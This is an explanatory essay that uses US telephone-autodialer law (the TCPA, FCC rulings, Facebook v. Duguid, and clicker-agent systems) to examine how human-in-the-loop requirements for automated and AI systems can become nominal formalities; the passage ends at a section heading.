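# When Human-in-the-Loop Requirements Become Formalities: Lessons from Autodialer Law for AI Oversight

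## What human-involvement requirements are, and why telephone dialers test them

A human-involvement requirement is a legal provision whose effect depends on whether a person takes part in an automated process. Lawmakers have written such provisions for credit decisions, hiring software, post removal on online platforms and telephone marketing, usually hoping that a person will catch mistakes a machine would miss. But the involvement can be nominal, meaning that the person carries out the required step without any real chance of changing the outcome.

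US regulation of machines that dial telephones provides a long record of the problem. A federal statute has restricted calls from "autodialers" since 1991, and for much of that time a machine's legal status could depend on whether a person had to start each call. US law never required a human to dial, and a person's part in the dialing only took the call outside a restriction. The record is therefore good evidence about laws that apply only when no person takes part, but weaker evidence about laws that require a person to supervise a machine.

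### Scope conditions and oversight duties

A scope condition makes a law's application depend on whether a human took part. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. If a bank employee really decides on a loan, the article does not cover the decision.

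An oversight duty requires a human to take part in or supervise an automated process. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The high-risk obligations do not yet apply in listed sectors, including employment, credit and education. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a mathematical study of penalties and human oversight, reports that their start date was postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

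One article can contain both devices. Article 22 permits fully automated decisions in some cases, for instance under national law. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto note in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) that safeguards such as a right to human intervention must then apply.

The two devices invite different evasions. A company facing a scope condition may already have a process that runs without people. It adds a person so that the law no longer applies, and it has every reason to add the cheapest person who counts. The people on the receiving end then lose the law's protection altogether. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of how AI developers use the phrase "human in the loop", raises this worry about the GDPR, questioning what anyone will know about decisions that fall outside its protection because they had some human involvement.

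A law that imposes an oversight duty applies whatever the company does, so adding a token human does not exempt the company. It must pay for a person either way, and it saves money by having that person handle more cases per hour and read less in each. This can happen without anyone intending it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human control within the process as the strongest and slowest kind, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as the number of cases rises.

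This difference affects how an outsider might spot the evasion. With a scope condition, the outsider can ask whether the company would employ the person if the law did not exist. If it would not, that is suspicious but not conclusive, since the legislature may have wanted companies to hire people who would do the job properly. With an oversight duty, every overseer is there because of the law, so that question doesn't help and the outsider has to examine the work itself.

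Presence is weak evidence in either case, for a reason Baum and Laux (2026) explain in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They call a person a "gate" if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, as when a computer may act only once a human approves. They call a person a "switch" if the process runs by default and the person can stop it or change its output, as when a human has a short time to veto. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision is a gate even if they give the decisions little thought, and Baum and Laux deny that being a gate makes that person an overseer. A switch who is well prepared and able to intervene may protect people better, even though a gate sounds like the stronger safeguard.

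Looking only at the wording, they conclude that a perfunctory human approval step can satisfy Article 22, whereas Article 14 requires a means of intervening that someone is able and ready to use. But the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, insists that human input be "meaningful", and a regulator that takes this position can refuse to count an approval clicked without review.

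### A test for real involvement

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer the most usable account of what "meaningful" might require. They take the purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and ask what must be true of a person who can reliably reduce it. Their answer has four parts:

- Causal power: the person can make a difference to the system or to its effects.
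- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what an intervention would do.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job the role calls for.

They argue that the first three together are what it takes to be morally responsible for an outcome. An effective overseer is responsible in that sense and also has the right aims.

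An inspector or a court cannot easily observe self-control or intentions, so for legal purposes it helps to recast the list as questions about the job: whether the person can affect the outcome, knows enough to judge it, has the time and authority to act, and has a reason to act. The last two questions replace states of mind with things that can be checked, such as the minutes allowed per case, the written power to overrule, and what happens to an employee who uses it. These checks miss some of what the original list covers. Sterz and colleagues worry about overseers whose work is so dull that their minds wander, and allowing more time per case does not help them.

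Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer's power to affect outcomes may consist of "pseudo-options", which only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work or objections that the workplace ignores by default. An option that is merely unattractive, such as halting a whole production line, is still real. They also describe how a reviewer's reasons to act may conflict, using the example of a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and correct unfairness in the software's ranking. Accountability can discourage overrides too, because a reviewer who must file a report after each one may let a bad output stand if they doubt that their explanation will hold up.

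The test's four questions can expose nominal involvement, but they cannot establish that real involvement is worthwhile. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe. A person could pass all four questions and still fail that standard, because people sometimes overrule a machine that was right. Schwemer and Koivisto go further and doubt the assumption, which they find throughout EU technology law, that involving a human makes a process more trustworthy, since humans are also flawed, only in more familiar ways.

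The number of overrides does not provide the answers either. A reviewer who attentively approves correct outputs changes nothing but would have stopped a bad one, and Baum and Laux count this as a large part of good oversight. A reviewer who was asleep could also have recorded no overrides. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* adds that Article 14 concerns the ability to override, which a regulator can verify no better than a client can.

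To see how the questions work together, suppose a company that rents out apartments uses software to reject applicants, and an employee, Dana, must press "Confirm" before any rejection goes out. Dana sees a name and a score. She handles 400 files in an eight-hour shift, or one every 72 seconds with no breaks. She can press "Return" instead, but that sends the file back to the same software, which gives it the same score. The company pays her a bonus for clearing files.

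Dana is a gate in the strict sense, since no rejection goes out without her, but she fails every question. Suppose the company fixed these problems one at a time. If "Return" sent the file to a manager who could offer a lease, Dana could affect the outcome, but a name and a score would give her no grounds for choosing which files to return. If the company then showed her the whole application, she would not have time to read it. If it also gave her fifteen minutes per file, she could read it, but she would still earn a bonus for confirming. She would have a real part in the decision only if the company removed the bonus too.

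If Dana spends fifteen minutes on each file, she gets through 32 a shift, and the company needs twelve or thirteen people to do what she used to do alone. That ratio explains most of the pressure on both legal devices. If a statute covered only rejections made without a human, it would be worth paying Dana to work at her old pace just to get the exemption. Under a statute that ordered human review, the company would have to employ somebody, but would have a strong reason to employ only one person.

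### The American telephone rules

Two federal agencies regulate telephone marketing in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates communications by wire and radio, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices.

The FCC applies the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). With some exceptions, the act prohibits callers from using an autodialer, or an artificial or prerecorded voice, to call cell phones and certain other numbers without consent. It also restricts artificial and prerecorded voices on calls to homes. The statute defines an autodialer as, roughly, a machine that can store or produce numbers with a random or sequential number generator and then dial them. People use the word much more loosely in everyday speech.

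Private lawsuits give the TCPA most of its force. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 for each one, and a court may raise that to as much as $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. A campaign of 10,000 unlawful calls therefore exposes a company to between $5 million and $15 million in damages. That exposure can make it worth paying employees to change how calls begin.

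The FTC regulates telemarketing through the Telemarketing Sales Rule (TSR). According to the FTC's 2006 notice, *Telemarketing Sales Rule*, Congress had directed the agency to prohibit patterns of unsolicited calls that a reasonable consumer would consider coercive or abusive of privacy. Since 2003 the TSR has limited abandoned calls, which are calls that a person answers but that the telemarketer does not connect to a live agent within two seconds of the person's completed greeting. The FTC has no jurisdiction over banks, insurance companies, airlines or common carriers such as telephone companies, or over calls within a single state. The FCC can regulate all of these, and it adopted a similar limit in 2003.

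Neither agency set out to require manual dialing. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991* (2003) stated that the act does not ban dialing technology and only prohibits using it to call certain numbers. The FTC (2003), in a letter to a lawyer for the telemarketing industry, accepted that the most aggressive automatic dialers were "an important feature of viable telemarketing operations".

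### Four ways to place a call

Most call attempts from a call center reach nobody. INFORMS's *Calling the smart way* (2017) reports that a Dutch call center using conventional dialing made about 31 attempts per representative per hour, of which between five and six ended as completed calls. Staff who wait through every unanswered ring therefore spend much of their paid time not talking to anyone. Each step away from manual dialing recovers some of that time but leaves the person less to decide.

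In manual dialing, the agent finds the number, keys in ten digits, waits, and talks if someone picks up. Preview dialing removes the searching and keying. SAP, the business-software company, describes it as software that shows the agent the customer's details before the call and lets the agent press one button to dial or another to skip to the next record. The agent still waits through the ringing. Preview dialing does fairly well on the four questions. The agent sees who is next, can decline, and has some reason to look at the screen first because the same agent will have to conduct the conversation.

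Clicker-launched dialing splits the work between two kinds of agent, as Parkhill explains in *Human Call Initiator (HCI) Clicker Agents*, a help page for the LiveVox call-center software. A "clicker agent" launches calls one at a time, with one click each, and never speaks to customers. When a customer answers, the software routes the call to a "closer agent", who speaks with the customer. Closers no longer wait for anyone to pick up. According to Parkhill, the call center can make more outbound calls than with ten-digit manual dialing and has a lower risk of liability under the TCPA.

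The clicker agent's LiveVox screen shows the calls in progress, the records remaining, the customers on hold and the closers available. Parkhill says these figures help the agent know how quickly to launch calls. Hilton Grand Vacations' *Brief in Opposition* (2021), which the timeshare company filed with the US Supreme Court, describes a similar screen. Its dialing agents saw the next customer's name and number, a "Make Call" button, and counts of busy sellers, free sellers and customers on hold. Nearly all of this information concerns the pace of calling, and very little concerns whether a particular customer should get a call. The clicker may not fully control even the pace. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Call Equipment That Requires Human Intervention Is Not an ATDS* (2020) describes a system in which the clickers' screens show no telephone number when no closer is free.

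In predictive dialing, software sets the pace of calls and there is no clicker. The dialer calls more numbers than there are free agents, timed so that an agent is likely to be free when someone answers. Suppose one person in five answers and one agent is free. A single call gives that agent a 20 percent chance of a conversation. Three calls at once raise the chance to 49 percent, but in about one round in ten, two or more people answer, and at least one of them gets silence or a hang-up. Large call centers do better than this because random variation partly averages out across many agents and calls.

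Douglas Samuelson, who invented the method in the late 1980s, presents it as an improvement for the public as well. In *Predictive Dialing for Outbound Telephone Call Centers* (1999), he writes that it kept operators busier and drastically reduced the calls that computer-directed systems abandoned. The FTC (2004) called abandonment an unavoidable consequence of predictive dialers. Both statements can be true, because better forecasts reduce abandoned calls at any given pace, but a center that wants its agents never to sit idle must still dial ahead of them. At the Dutch call center, the dialer abandoned 1.9 percent of attempts under the conventional method, or more than one person every two hours for each representative on shift.

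A call launched by a clicker and a predictive call can look identical to the person who answers. In both cases, the phone rings and a salesperson who did not dial the number comes on the line. Hilton Grand Vacations explained frankly to the Supreme Court why a business would still pay for the clicker. After the FCC began describing autodialers in terms of dialing without human intervention, the company argued, businesses could either keep their automated equipment and risk lawsuits or use "more expensive, less efficient equipment" that needed a person. Hilton chose the second option. One could say that it added a token human or that it did what its regulator's words suggested, and both descriptions fit the facts.

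It would be unfair to fault clicker agents as failed overseers, because no rule told them to judge whether a call was proper. For the same reason, we cannot learn from the telephone record how well people would have judged if a law had required it. The FCC justified the autodialer restriction on the grounds that such calls threatened public safety when they reached emergency lines and hospitals, that they shifted marketing costs onto people who paid for incoming calls, and that a machine could dial thousands of numbers in a short time. Given those reasons, a human at the keypad mattered, if at all, because dialing by hand limited the number of calls. The limits on abandoned calls come closer to an oversight duty, since they push callers to have a live agent ready when someone answers, but that agent is there to talk to the customer and has no authority over the machine.

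## How the law defined an autodialer, and how callers moved outside the definition

In 1991, Congress defined an autodialer by where the machine got telephone numbers and whether it could dial them. The definition did not mention human callers. The FCC introduced the idea of human intervention in 2003, when many telemarketers had already stopped using the kind of machine Congress described. Courts disagreed for years over whether the agency's idea belonged in the statute, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that an autodialer must have a number generator.

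### The 1991 definition

In *Marks v. Crunch San Diego*, Judge Sandra Ikuta (2018), writing for the federal appeals court that covers the western states, describes the machines of the time, some of which dialed blocks of consecutive numbers and others random ten-digit strings. Congress heard that 300,000 telemarketers were calling more than 18 million Americans a day, or about 60 each, while a single autodialer could ring as many as 1,000 phones and play each a recorded message. Because nobody had chosen the numbers, the calls also reached emergency services, and a machine dialing a block of numbers could ring every line in a hospital. Some machines held the line until the message ended, even after the person hung up. One member of Congress told of a New York mother who tried to call an ambulance for her injured child and found a computer call on the line that would not disconnect.

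The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, covers equipment that has "the capacity" to do two things:

- "to store or produce telephone numbers to be called", followed by a comma and the words "using a random or sequential number generator"
- "to dial such numbers"

A random number generator makes up telephone numbers. A sequential one counts upward, from 555-0100 to 555-0101 and so on. Both produce numbers regardless of who has them, or whether anyone does.

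"Capacity" means that equipment can be an autodialer because of what it is able to do, whatever the caller is using it for, so a company can't escape the definition by switching off the number generator for one campaign. But Congress did not specify whether the equipment must have the ability now. An office computer with dialing software may have no number generator today, but a programmer could add one in an afternoon. If that possibility counts, almost every computer and modern phone is an autodialer; if not, a company can avoid the definition by deleting the generator and still use the rest of the machine.

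"Store or produce" causes more trouble. It is easy to picture a machine producing numbers with a generator, and hard to picture one storing numbers that way, since generators make numbers and do not keep them. Lawyers proposed two main ways to make sense of the sentence:

- On the narrow reading, the phrase about the generator applies to both verbs. A machine is an autodialer only if it can use a generator to store numbers or to produce them.
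- On the broad reading, the phrase applies only to "produce". A machine is an autodialer if it can store numbers from any source and dial them.

A company that dials from a customer list is covered only under the broad reading, regardless of how many calls its equipment makes or how little its employees have to do with them. Neither clause mentions a person. The only indirect reference to human involvement is the word "automatic" in "automatic telephone dialing system".

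### Customer lists and the FCC's argument of 2003

Random dialing wastes calls on numbers that are out of service or belong to people with no interest in the product. The FCC reported that by 2003, calling from lists had become far more cost-effective, and that in most cases telemarketers loaded the numbers into the equipment themselves. Predictive dialers worked this way, and their main feature was timing the calls, which does not depend on where the numbers come from.

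The industry argued that predictive dialers were not autodialers because they did not dial randomly or sequentially. Companies had a good commercial reason to switch to lists regardless of the law, so it would be unfair to call the switch an evasion. A company like Hilton Grand Vacations, by contrast, used clicker agents because of the law. Still, the switch left the industry with little use for the number generators that the statute was written about.

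The FCC decided that predictive dialers were autodialers anyway. Its argument went roughly as follows:

1. The statute covers equipment that stores numbers as well as equipment that produces them, and it requires only the capacity to do so.
2. Congress expected the FCC to take account of changes in technology.
3. The basic function of dialing equipment had not changed. It was still "the capacity to dial numbers without human intervention".
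4. Lists were only a cheaper source of numbers for equipment with that function.
5. Congress was worried about automated calls to emergency lines, health care facilities and cell phones.
6. If predictive dialers fell outside the definition, a company could lawfully call those same numbers by adding a list and some software to a machine that it could not lawfully use without them. Congress would not have wanted the prohibition to be so easy to circumvent.

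The third premise matters most and has the least support in the text. Congress had defined an autodialer by how it gets numbers, and the FCC redefined it by how it dials them. The rest is persuasive if one accepts the FCC's redefinition, because a predictive dialer chooses when to call and places the call without a person.

The sixth premise is weaker than it looks, because dialing from lists does not expose emergency lines to the same danger as random dialing. A company can remove hospitals and fire stations from a list, but a random number generator will reach them sooner or later. The argument is much stronger for cell phones, because many owners paid for incoming calls in 2003, and an unwanted call cost them the same whether the number was randomly generated or came from a list.

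The FCC had another argument that did not depend on human intervention. It found that, with the right software, the hardware in a predictive dialer could dial numbers at random or in sequence, even if the company using it only dialed from a list. If so, the machine had the necessary "capacity" even on the narrow reading. The FCC did not have to choose between its arguments in 2003, because both covered the predictive dialers it was considering. But a machine that can only dial from a list would qualify only under the human-intervention argument, because it dials without human intervention but has no random or sequential number generator.

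The FCC treated dialing "without human intervention" as the basic function of an autodialer, which limited the statute's scope by a condition that Congress had not written. This gave callers a reason to put a person into the dialing process, and sellers of clicker systems offered a cheap way to do it.

### The rulings of 2008, 2012 and 2015

ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, asked the FCC to reconsider. Its members called particular people who owed money, so they had no use for random numbers. In 2008 the FCC refused and repeated that predictive dialers were autodialers. In 2012 it went further and, as Ikuta recounts, stated that the definition covered equipment that could generate numbers and dial them without human intervention, whether the numbers it called came from a generator or a list.

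By 2015 the FCC had 21 petitions to answer, many of them about new technology. Its *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2015) confirmed that callers could not avoid the need for consent just because they were not "currently" or "presently" dialing random or sequential numbers. The agency also decided that a machine's capacity included its "potential functionalities". This did not cover every machine that someone could conceivably modify, since a merely "theoretical" potential was not enough. The legal news site Mondaq pointed out that the FCC's only example of a theoretical potential was a rotary-dial phone.

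The FCC dealt more convincingly with companies that split a dialer's functions between them. One company might store customer information and write the messages while another sent them, so that neither owned equipment that could do the whole job. The FCC ruled that their combined equipment was an autodialer if it had the required capacity. This closed an obvious loophole without extending the definition to ordinary phones.

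The FCC was much less clear about human intervention. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC's TCPA Order Offers Little Clarity or Relief* (2015) interpreted the order to mean that any equipment able to dial without human intervention, and so to dial thousands of numbers quickly, was an autodialer. But the FCC declined petitioners' request to confirm that a machine must have this ability to be an autodialer. Whether a machine qualified would depend on how it worked. A company could therefore pay for a human in the process and still not know whether that took its equipment outside the legal definition.

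The owners of ordinary phones had a similar problem. The FCC said that speed dialing on consumer equipment was not autodialing, but it refused to exempt smartphones as a category. It said it would monitor complaints and lawsuits and clarify the matter later if necessary.

Such vagueness is expensive under a statute that lets people sue over every call. *Unplanned Obsolescence*, a Michigan Law Review article, points out that the statute does not cap total damages.

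### The appeals courts divide

In 2018, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled on a challenge by companies to the 2015 order in *ACA International v. FCC*. It threw out the FCC's account of an autodialer, partly because the agency's idea of "capacity" was too broad. Any smartphone can gain new functions when its owner downloads an app, so the definition could cover almost any smartphone, and the court refused to accept that nearly every American was a "TCPA-violator-in-waiting".

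The other ground was inconsistency. The FCC had treated the ability to generate random or sequential numbers as necessary in one passage and dialing from a list as enough in another. The judges thought the agency might be free to adopt either view, but not both in the same order. They also criticized the FCC for calling dialing without human intervention a basic function of an autodialer while declining to make it a requirement.

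Other appeals courts now had to interpret the statute for themselves. Each of these courts, called a circuit, binds only the trial courts in its region (the D.C. court had jurisdiction over the FCC's order). In 2018 the Third Circuit rejected a claim against Yahoo because the plaintiff had no evidence that Yahoo's system could generate random or sequential numbers. A few months later the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Marks*.

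Jordan Marks joined a gym, Crunch Fitness, which sent him three promotional text messages over eleven months. A Crunch employee would log in to a web service, select the recipients, write the message and choose a time, and the service would then send the texts automatically. Ikuta found the statutory definition ambiguous and thought both sides had to add words to make sense of it, so she looked at the rest of the act.

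Ikuta's main evidence was that Congress had allowed autodialed calls to people who consented. A company can use this exception only by dialing from a list of those people, so she reasoned that Congress must have known autodialers could use lists. She drew the same conclusion from a 2015 amendment that exempted calls made to collect debts owed to the United States. Congress also left the definition unchanged in that amendment, although the FCC had been applying it to lists for years, and Ikuta inferred that Congress approved of the FCC's interpretation.

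These arguments are suggestive, but there are good replies to them. The exceptions for consent and government debt also apply to calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice, so they would have a purpose even if no autodialer ever used a list. A machine with a number generator might also sometimes dial from a list. And Congress may have left the definition alone only because it was waiting for a court to rule on the FCC's latest interpretation, which was under challenge when Congress passed the amendment.

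Crunch also argued that its service was not an autodialer because people had to operate it. Ikuta rejected this because the service sent the texts itself once an employee had set it up. She reasoned that somebody has to switch on any machine, and that Congress was concerned with automatic dialing rather than with machines that run without any human control. She quoted a witness who had told Congress about an advertisement promising that using an autodialer was like turning on a radio.

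The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, welcomed the decision, noting in *Groundbreaking New Ninth Circuit TCPA Decision* that the ruling covered the predictive dialers used by most robocallers. By the end of 2020, the Second and Sixth Circuits had also adopted the broad reading, while the Seventh and Eleventh had joined the Third in adopting the narrow one, so a company sending the same texts from the same list could face ruinous damages in California but none in Illinois.

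### *Facebook v. Duguid*

The Supreme Court took up the question in a case about security alerts. Noah Duguid had no Facebook account and had never given the company his number, but Facebook kept texting him that someone had tried to log in to his account from an unknown browser. According to Courthouse News, the texts continued after he asked Facebook to stop. The Court mentioned that the number's previous holder had likely used it to sign up.

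Facebook's system sent the alerts automatically to numbers in its database. The Ninth Circuit, applying *Marks*, let Duguid's lawsuit go ahead. The FCC had for years defended a broader definition, but the federal government then sided with Facebook in the Supreme Court, according to the docket in CertPool's *Facebook, Inc. v. Noah Duguid, et al*.

All nine justices ruled for Facebook in April 2021, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the opinion, which is mostly about grammar. The Court held that a machine is an autodialer only if it can store phone numbers, or produce them, by means of a random or sequential number generator.

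She started from the series-qualifier canon, a rule of thumb that a phrase following a simple list of nouns or verbs normally applies to the whole list. The Court illustrated this with a teacher who tells students not to "complete or check" their homework, using homework-help websites. No student would think that the teacher had banned completing homework. In the same way, "using a random or sequential number generator" should apply to both "store" and "produce". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2021) highlights two further points. "Store or produce telephone numbers to be called" is a short, unified clause, so it would be odd for the phrase that follows to apply to only part of it, and the comma before that phrase suggests that it applies to both verbs.

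Duguid's lawyer was Bryan Garner, who with the late Justice Antonin Scalia had written the book on legal interpretation that Sotomayor quoted against him. Garner argued that a reader should attach the phrase to the verb it fits, and that a generator fits "produce" but not "store". He also denied that the comma settled anything. In a passage NBC Connecticut quotes, he and his colleagues wrote that the comma means readers should look farther back but "does not tell the reader how far back".

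The Court replied that a machine could use a generator to store numbers. For instance, it might use one to decide the order in which to pick numbers from an existing list, then store them for dialing later. This answered Garner's objection but created a problem, because the example sounds like something a predictive dialer might do with a customer list.

Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but thought the majority relied too heavily on the canon, treating it as a rule when it is only a presumption about how people write. Adam Crews (2021), in *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon*, called Alito's doubts "exactly right". The grammatical argument seems too weak to settle the case alone. Several appeals judges had read the same sentence carefully and disagreed, and the phrase fits one of the two verbs much better than the other.

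The stronger objection to the broad reading was practical. An ordinary cell phone would count as an autodialer because it stores numbers and dials them. Amanda Shanor's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* explains that the phone's owner could then face heavy damages for speed dialing or sending automatic replies to texts. The Court thought Duguid was offering a "chainsaw" when Congress had taken a "scalpel" to specific problems, such as calls to emergency lines and calls that tie up several lines of one business.

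Duguid responded with the FCC's old idea that ordinary phones are not autodialers because they need human intervention to dial. The Court answered in a footnote that all devices need some human intervention, whether a person sets a phone to reply to texts automatically or instructs a computer to dial random numbers. The justices declined to read the statute as requiring them to decide "how much automation is too much".

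That footnote removed the main support for the human-intervention test in the federal definition. The justices found that courts would have trouble measuring human involvement and that Congress had supplied a different test. They did not find that human involvement was irrelevant to the harm that calls do. A number generator is a component, so an engineer can usually tell a court whether a machine has one, but nobody can give the same kind of answer about whether a person's part in a process is large enough.

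Duguid also warned that a ruling for Facebook would cause a flood of robocalls. The Court thought this exaggerated, because the separate restriction on artificial and prerecorded voices would remain. It answered the complaint that number generators were obsolete by saying that updating the statute was Congress's job.

### Three devices under the two readings

The two readings give these results for a predictive dialer, a smartphone and a login alert:

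| Device | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive dialer loaded with a customer list | Autodialer | Not an autodialer, unless it can also use a number generator |
| Smartphone | Autodialer, unless courts also require it to dial without a person | Not an autodialer, unless an app that the owner could install counts as "capacity" |
| Facebook's login alert | Autodialer | Not an autodialer |

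Of the three, the predictive dialer is closest to what bothered Congress in 1991. It makes large numbers of unsolicited calls, some of which reach only a dead line, yet under the narrow reading the autodialer restriction does not cover it. Supporters of the broad reading can fairly object that the statute now covers a machine hardly anyone uses and leaves out its replacement.

Both readings of the definition have trouble excluding smartphones. The broad reading needs a rule about human intervention to exclude them, and a phone that sends automatic replies would be a hard case for any such rule. The narrow reading excludes them only if "capacity" means what a phone can do now. *Duguid* did not settle that point. If a court accepted the FCC's 2015 view that capacity includes "potential functionalities," smartphones would again count as autodialers, the problem that led the court in *ACA International*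 to reject the FCC's interpretation.

The login alert involves the least human action of the three. A stranger's attempt to log in triggers it, and no employee selects the number or presses a button. Yet most people who receive such a message want it. The account holder has given Facebook the number and presumably agreed to alerts, which makes them lawful on either reading. But the number may later be reassigned to someone else. The FCC's 2015 order allowed a caller who had no reason to know of the change only one call to the reassigned number without liability. On the broad reading, a company that sends useful messages to its own customers could therefore owe $500 for each further text that reached a number's new owner.

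A test based on human involvement is difficult to rely on because a company's use of automation is some guide to how many calls it can make, but little guide to whether the people who get them will mind.

### The case for the narrow reading

The best argument for the narrow reading is that Congress had a particular danger in mind. Midland Credit Management (2020), a debt buyer that filed a brief supporting Facebook, argued that lawmakers were concerned about random and sequential dialing because of its effects on emergency services and mobile phones, and because telemarketers in particular relied on it. This fits the history well, since a machine that dials every number in a block will reach a hospital ward, which a company calling its own customers generally will not do.

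Midland also accused the FCC, with some justification, of abandoning its original interpretation. In 1992 the agency said the restriction did not apply to speed dialing because the numbers were not generated in a random or sequential fashion. That explanation makes little sense if dialing from a stored list is enough to make a device an autodialer.

A company facing up to $1,500 per call should be able to find out in advance whether its equipment is covered, but for most of the period between 2003 and 2021 it could not. The FCC changed its emphasis from one order to the next, the D.C. court struck down its explanation, and other courts disagreed with one another. Midland, a debt buyer with an obvious interest in making the complaint, blamed the broad interpretation for a surge in lawsuits.

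The narrow reading also harms consumers less than its critics sometimes suggest, because the TCPA has other protections. Since 2003 people have been able to register their cell phones on the national do-not-call registry, and its rules apply to telephone solicitations whether a machine or a person dials. Someone who receives more than one unlawful solicitation from the same company within twelve months can sue for up to $500 per call. The company has a defense if it took due care to set up reasonable procedures to prevent such calls.

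For sales calls, that is arguably a better rule than any definition of an autodialer, because it depends on whether the person wants the call, so a company gains nothing by hiring someone to click. But calls from a business with an existing relationship to the customer are not solicitations under the statute, and neither are most debt-collection calls. If a collector with a predictive dialer and live agents keeps calling the wrong person's cell phone, the do-not-call rules usually won't help that person, and after *Duguid* the autodialer restriction probably won't either.

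### After *Duguid*

Plaintiffs soon tried to use the Court's remark about picking numbers from a list. In *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), a man who had entered his number on an insurance website argued that the company's system was an autodialer because it used a sequential number generator to decide the order in which to contact customers. The Ninth Circuit, which had decided *Marks* four years earlier, rejected the argument and held that an autodialer must generate telephone numbers. Under the plaintiff's reading, almost any software that sorts a list could be an autodialer.

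In 2024, the Second Circuit, which had also favored the broad reading, affirmed the dismissal of a lawsuit over a marketing text sent automatically to numbers on an existing list. One of the three judges dissented in part. Plaintiffs can still sue over artificial voices or violations of the do-not-call rules, so the total number of TCPA lawsuits is a poor measure of how much *Duguid* changed.

In 2021, Florida tried to fill the gap with a law that prohibited sales calls made without written consent using an automated system for the "selection or dialing" of telephone numbers. It let people sue for $500 per call. The law did not mention number generators, and it applied if software either chose whom to call or dialed the number, even if an employee did the other step.

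In 2023, after a wave of lawsuits and complaints from businesses, the legislature changed "or" to "and", so the definition now covers only systems that automate both selection and dialing. The amendment also gave companies fifteen days to stop texting a person who replied "STOP" before that person could sue over texts.

Under the 2021 version, which used "or", a company could stay outside the definition only if people both selected and dialed the numbers. Under the amended version, a person needs to do only one of these jobs, and the company will naturally choose whichever is cheaper. An employee might select a list of 50,000 customers in a few seconds and leave the dialing to software. Whether that counts as human selection is the same kind of question that the Supreme Court had declined to answer about dialing. Oklahoma's 2022 law and Maryland's 2023 law use "or", so callers have less room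 to avoid those definitions.

The FCC has lost much of its power to settle such questions. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) lists seven appeals courts that had required trial judges to follow the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA. In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected that rule 6–3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about unsolicited faxes. Trial courts must now interpret the statute for themselves, while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect".

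Justice Elena Kagan dissented. Telecompetitor's *Supreme Court Weakens Influence of FCC on Lower Courts* reports her view that a party that passes up the chance to challenge an agency's order when it is issued should not be able to contest its validity later in an enforcement case. Her approach would have let callers rely on an FCC ruling once the time for challenges had passed. The majority's decision can hurt businesses as well as help them. In *McLaughlin*, the lower courts had followed an FCC ruling that favored the defendant.

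The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a free-market group, said *McLaughlin* fundamentally reoriented TCPA litigation toward independent judgment by trial courts. Its effect on autodialers is more limited, because trial judges must still follow the Supreme Court's decision in *Duguid*. *McLaughlin* mainly prevents the FCC from bringing predictive dialers back under the restriction with a new order that would bind the courts.

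As of late 2026, the federal definition of an autodialer still has its 1991 wording. It generally doesn't cover a company that dials from a list with a live agent on each call, whether a clicker agent or a computer starts the call. The amount of human involvement matters mostly under state laws such as Florida's.

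## Whether one click counts as human intervention

Before *Duguid*, a debt collector's liability for calling a cell phone could depend on whether a worker had clicked a mouse. Many trial judges followed the FCC's human-intervention test and had to decide how little a person could do and still count as intervening. They consistently held that systems requiring a click for every call were not autodialers. They disagreed more about texting platforms, where a single click can send thousands of messages.

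### How a clicker system works

Many of these cases involved the Human Call Initiator (HCI), one of four dialers that LiveVox offered on a single online platform. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Meier v. Allied Interstate, LLC* (2020) describes it in detail. Richard Meier, who represented himself, had sued a debt collector that called his cell phone about 77 times in a month while looking for a Mr. Chapman. When Allied, the debt collector, ran a calling campaign on HCI, it went like this:

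1. Allied uploaded a file of phone numbers and customer records, which LiveVox kept in a "Campaign Database".
2. Allied chose the settings for the campaign, including which dialer to use, and pressed "play".
3. The software sent the numbers to a call distributor, which displayed them to a clicker agent on a web page.
4. The clicker agent clicked on a number. The software put the call in a queue, passed it through servers reserved for calls that people start, and sent it out to the telephone network.
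5. The servers detected whether a person or an answering machine had picked up.
6. If it was a person, the distributor routed the call to a closer agent, who clicked to join and did the talking.

No numbers appeared when no closer was free, but Allied still made at least 10,000 calls a day with HCI.

Allied had decided whom to call before any clicker started work. Software set when each number appeared, detected whether a person had answered, and routed the call to a closer. The clicker chose the exact moment of the call and, perhaps, whether to make it at all.

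The evidence varies on whether agents could decline a call. Maurice Collins, who sued a student-loan company over 206 calls in ten months, argued that HCI's clickers could not choose, decline or skip a number, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *District of New Jersey Grants Summary Judgment in Favor of Defendant* (2019). If so, a clicker who objected to a call could only stop working. Hilton Grand Vacations used a different system. Its expert testified that agents could choose not to call and that they, rather than the software, set the rate of dialing, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations Company, LLC* (2018). But those agents knew only a customer's name and number, so they had little basis for deciding not to call.

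### Why courts accepted the click

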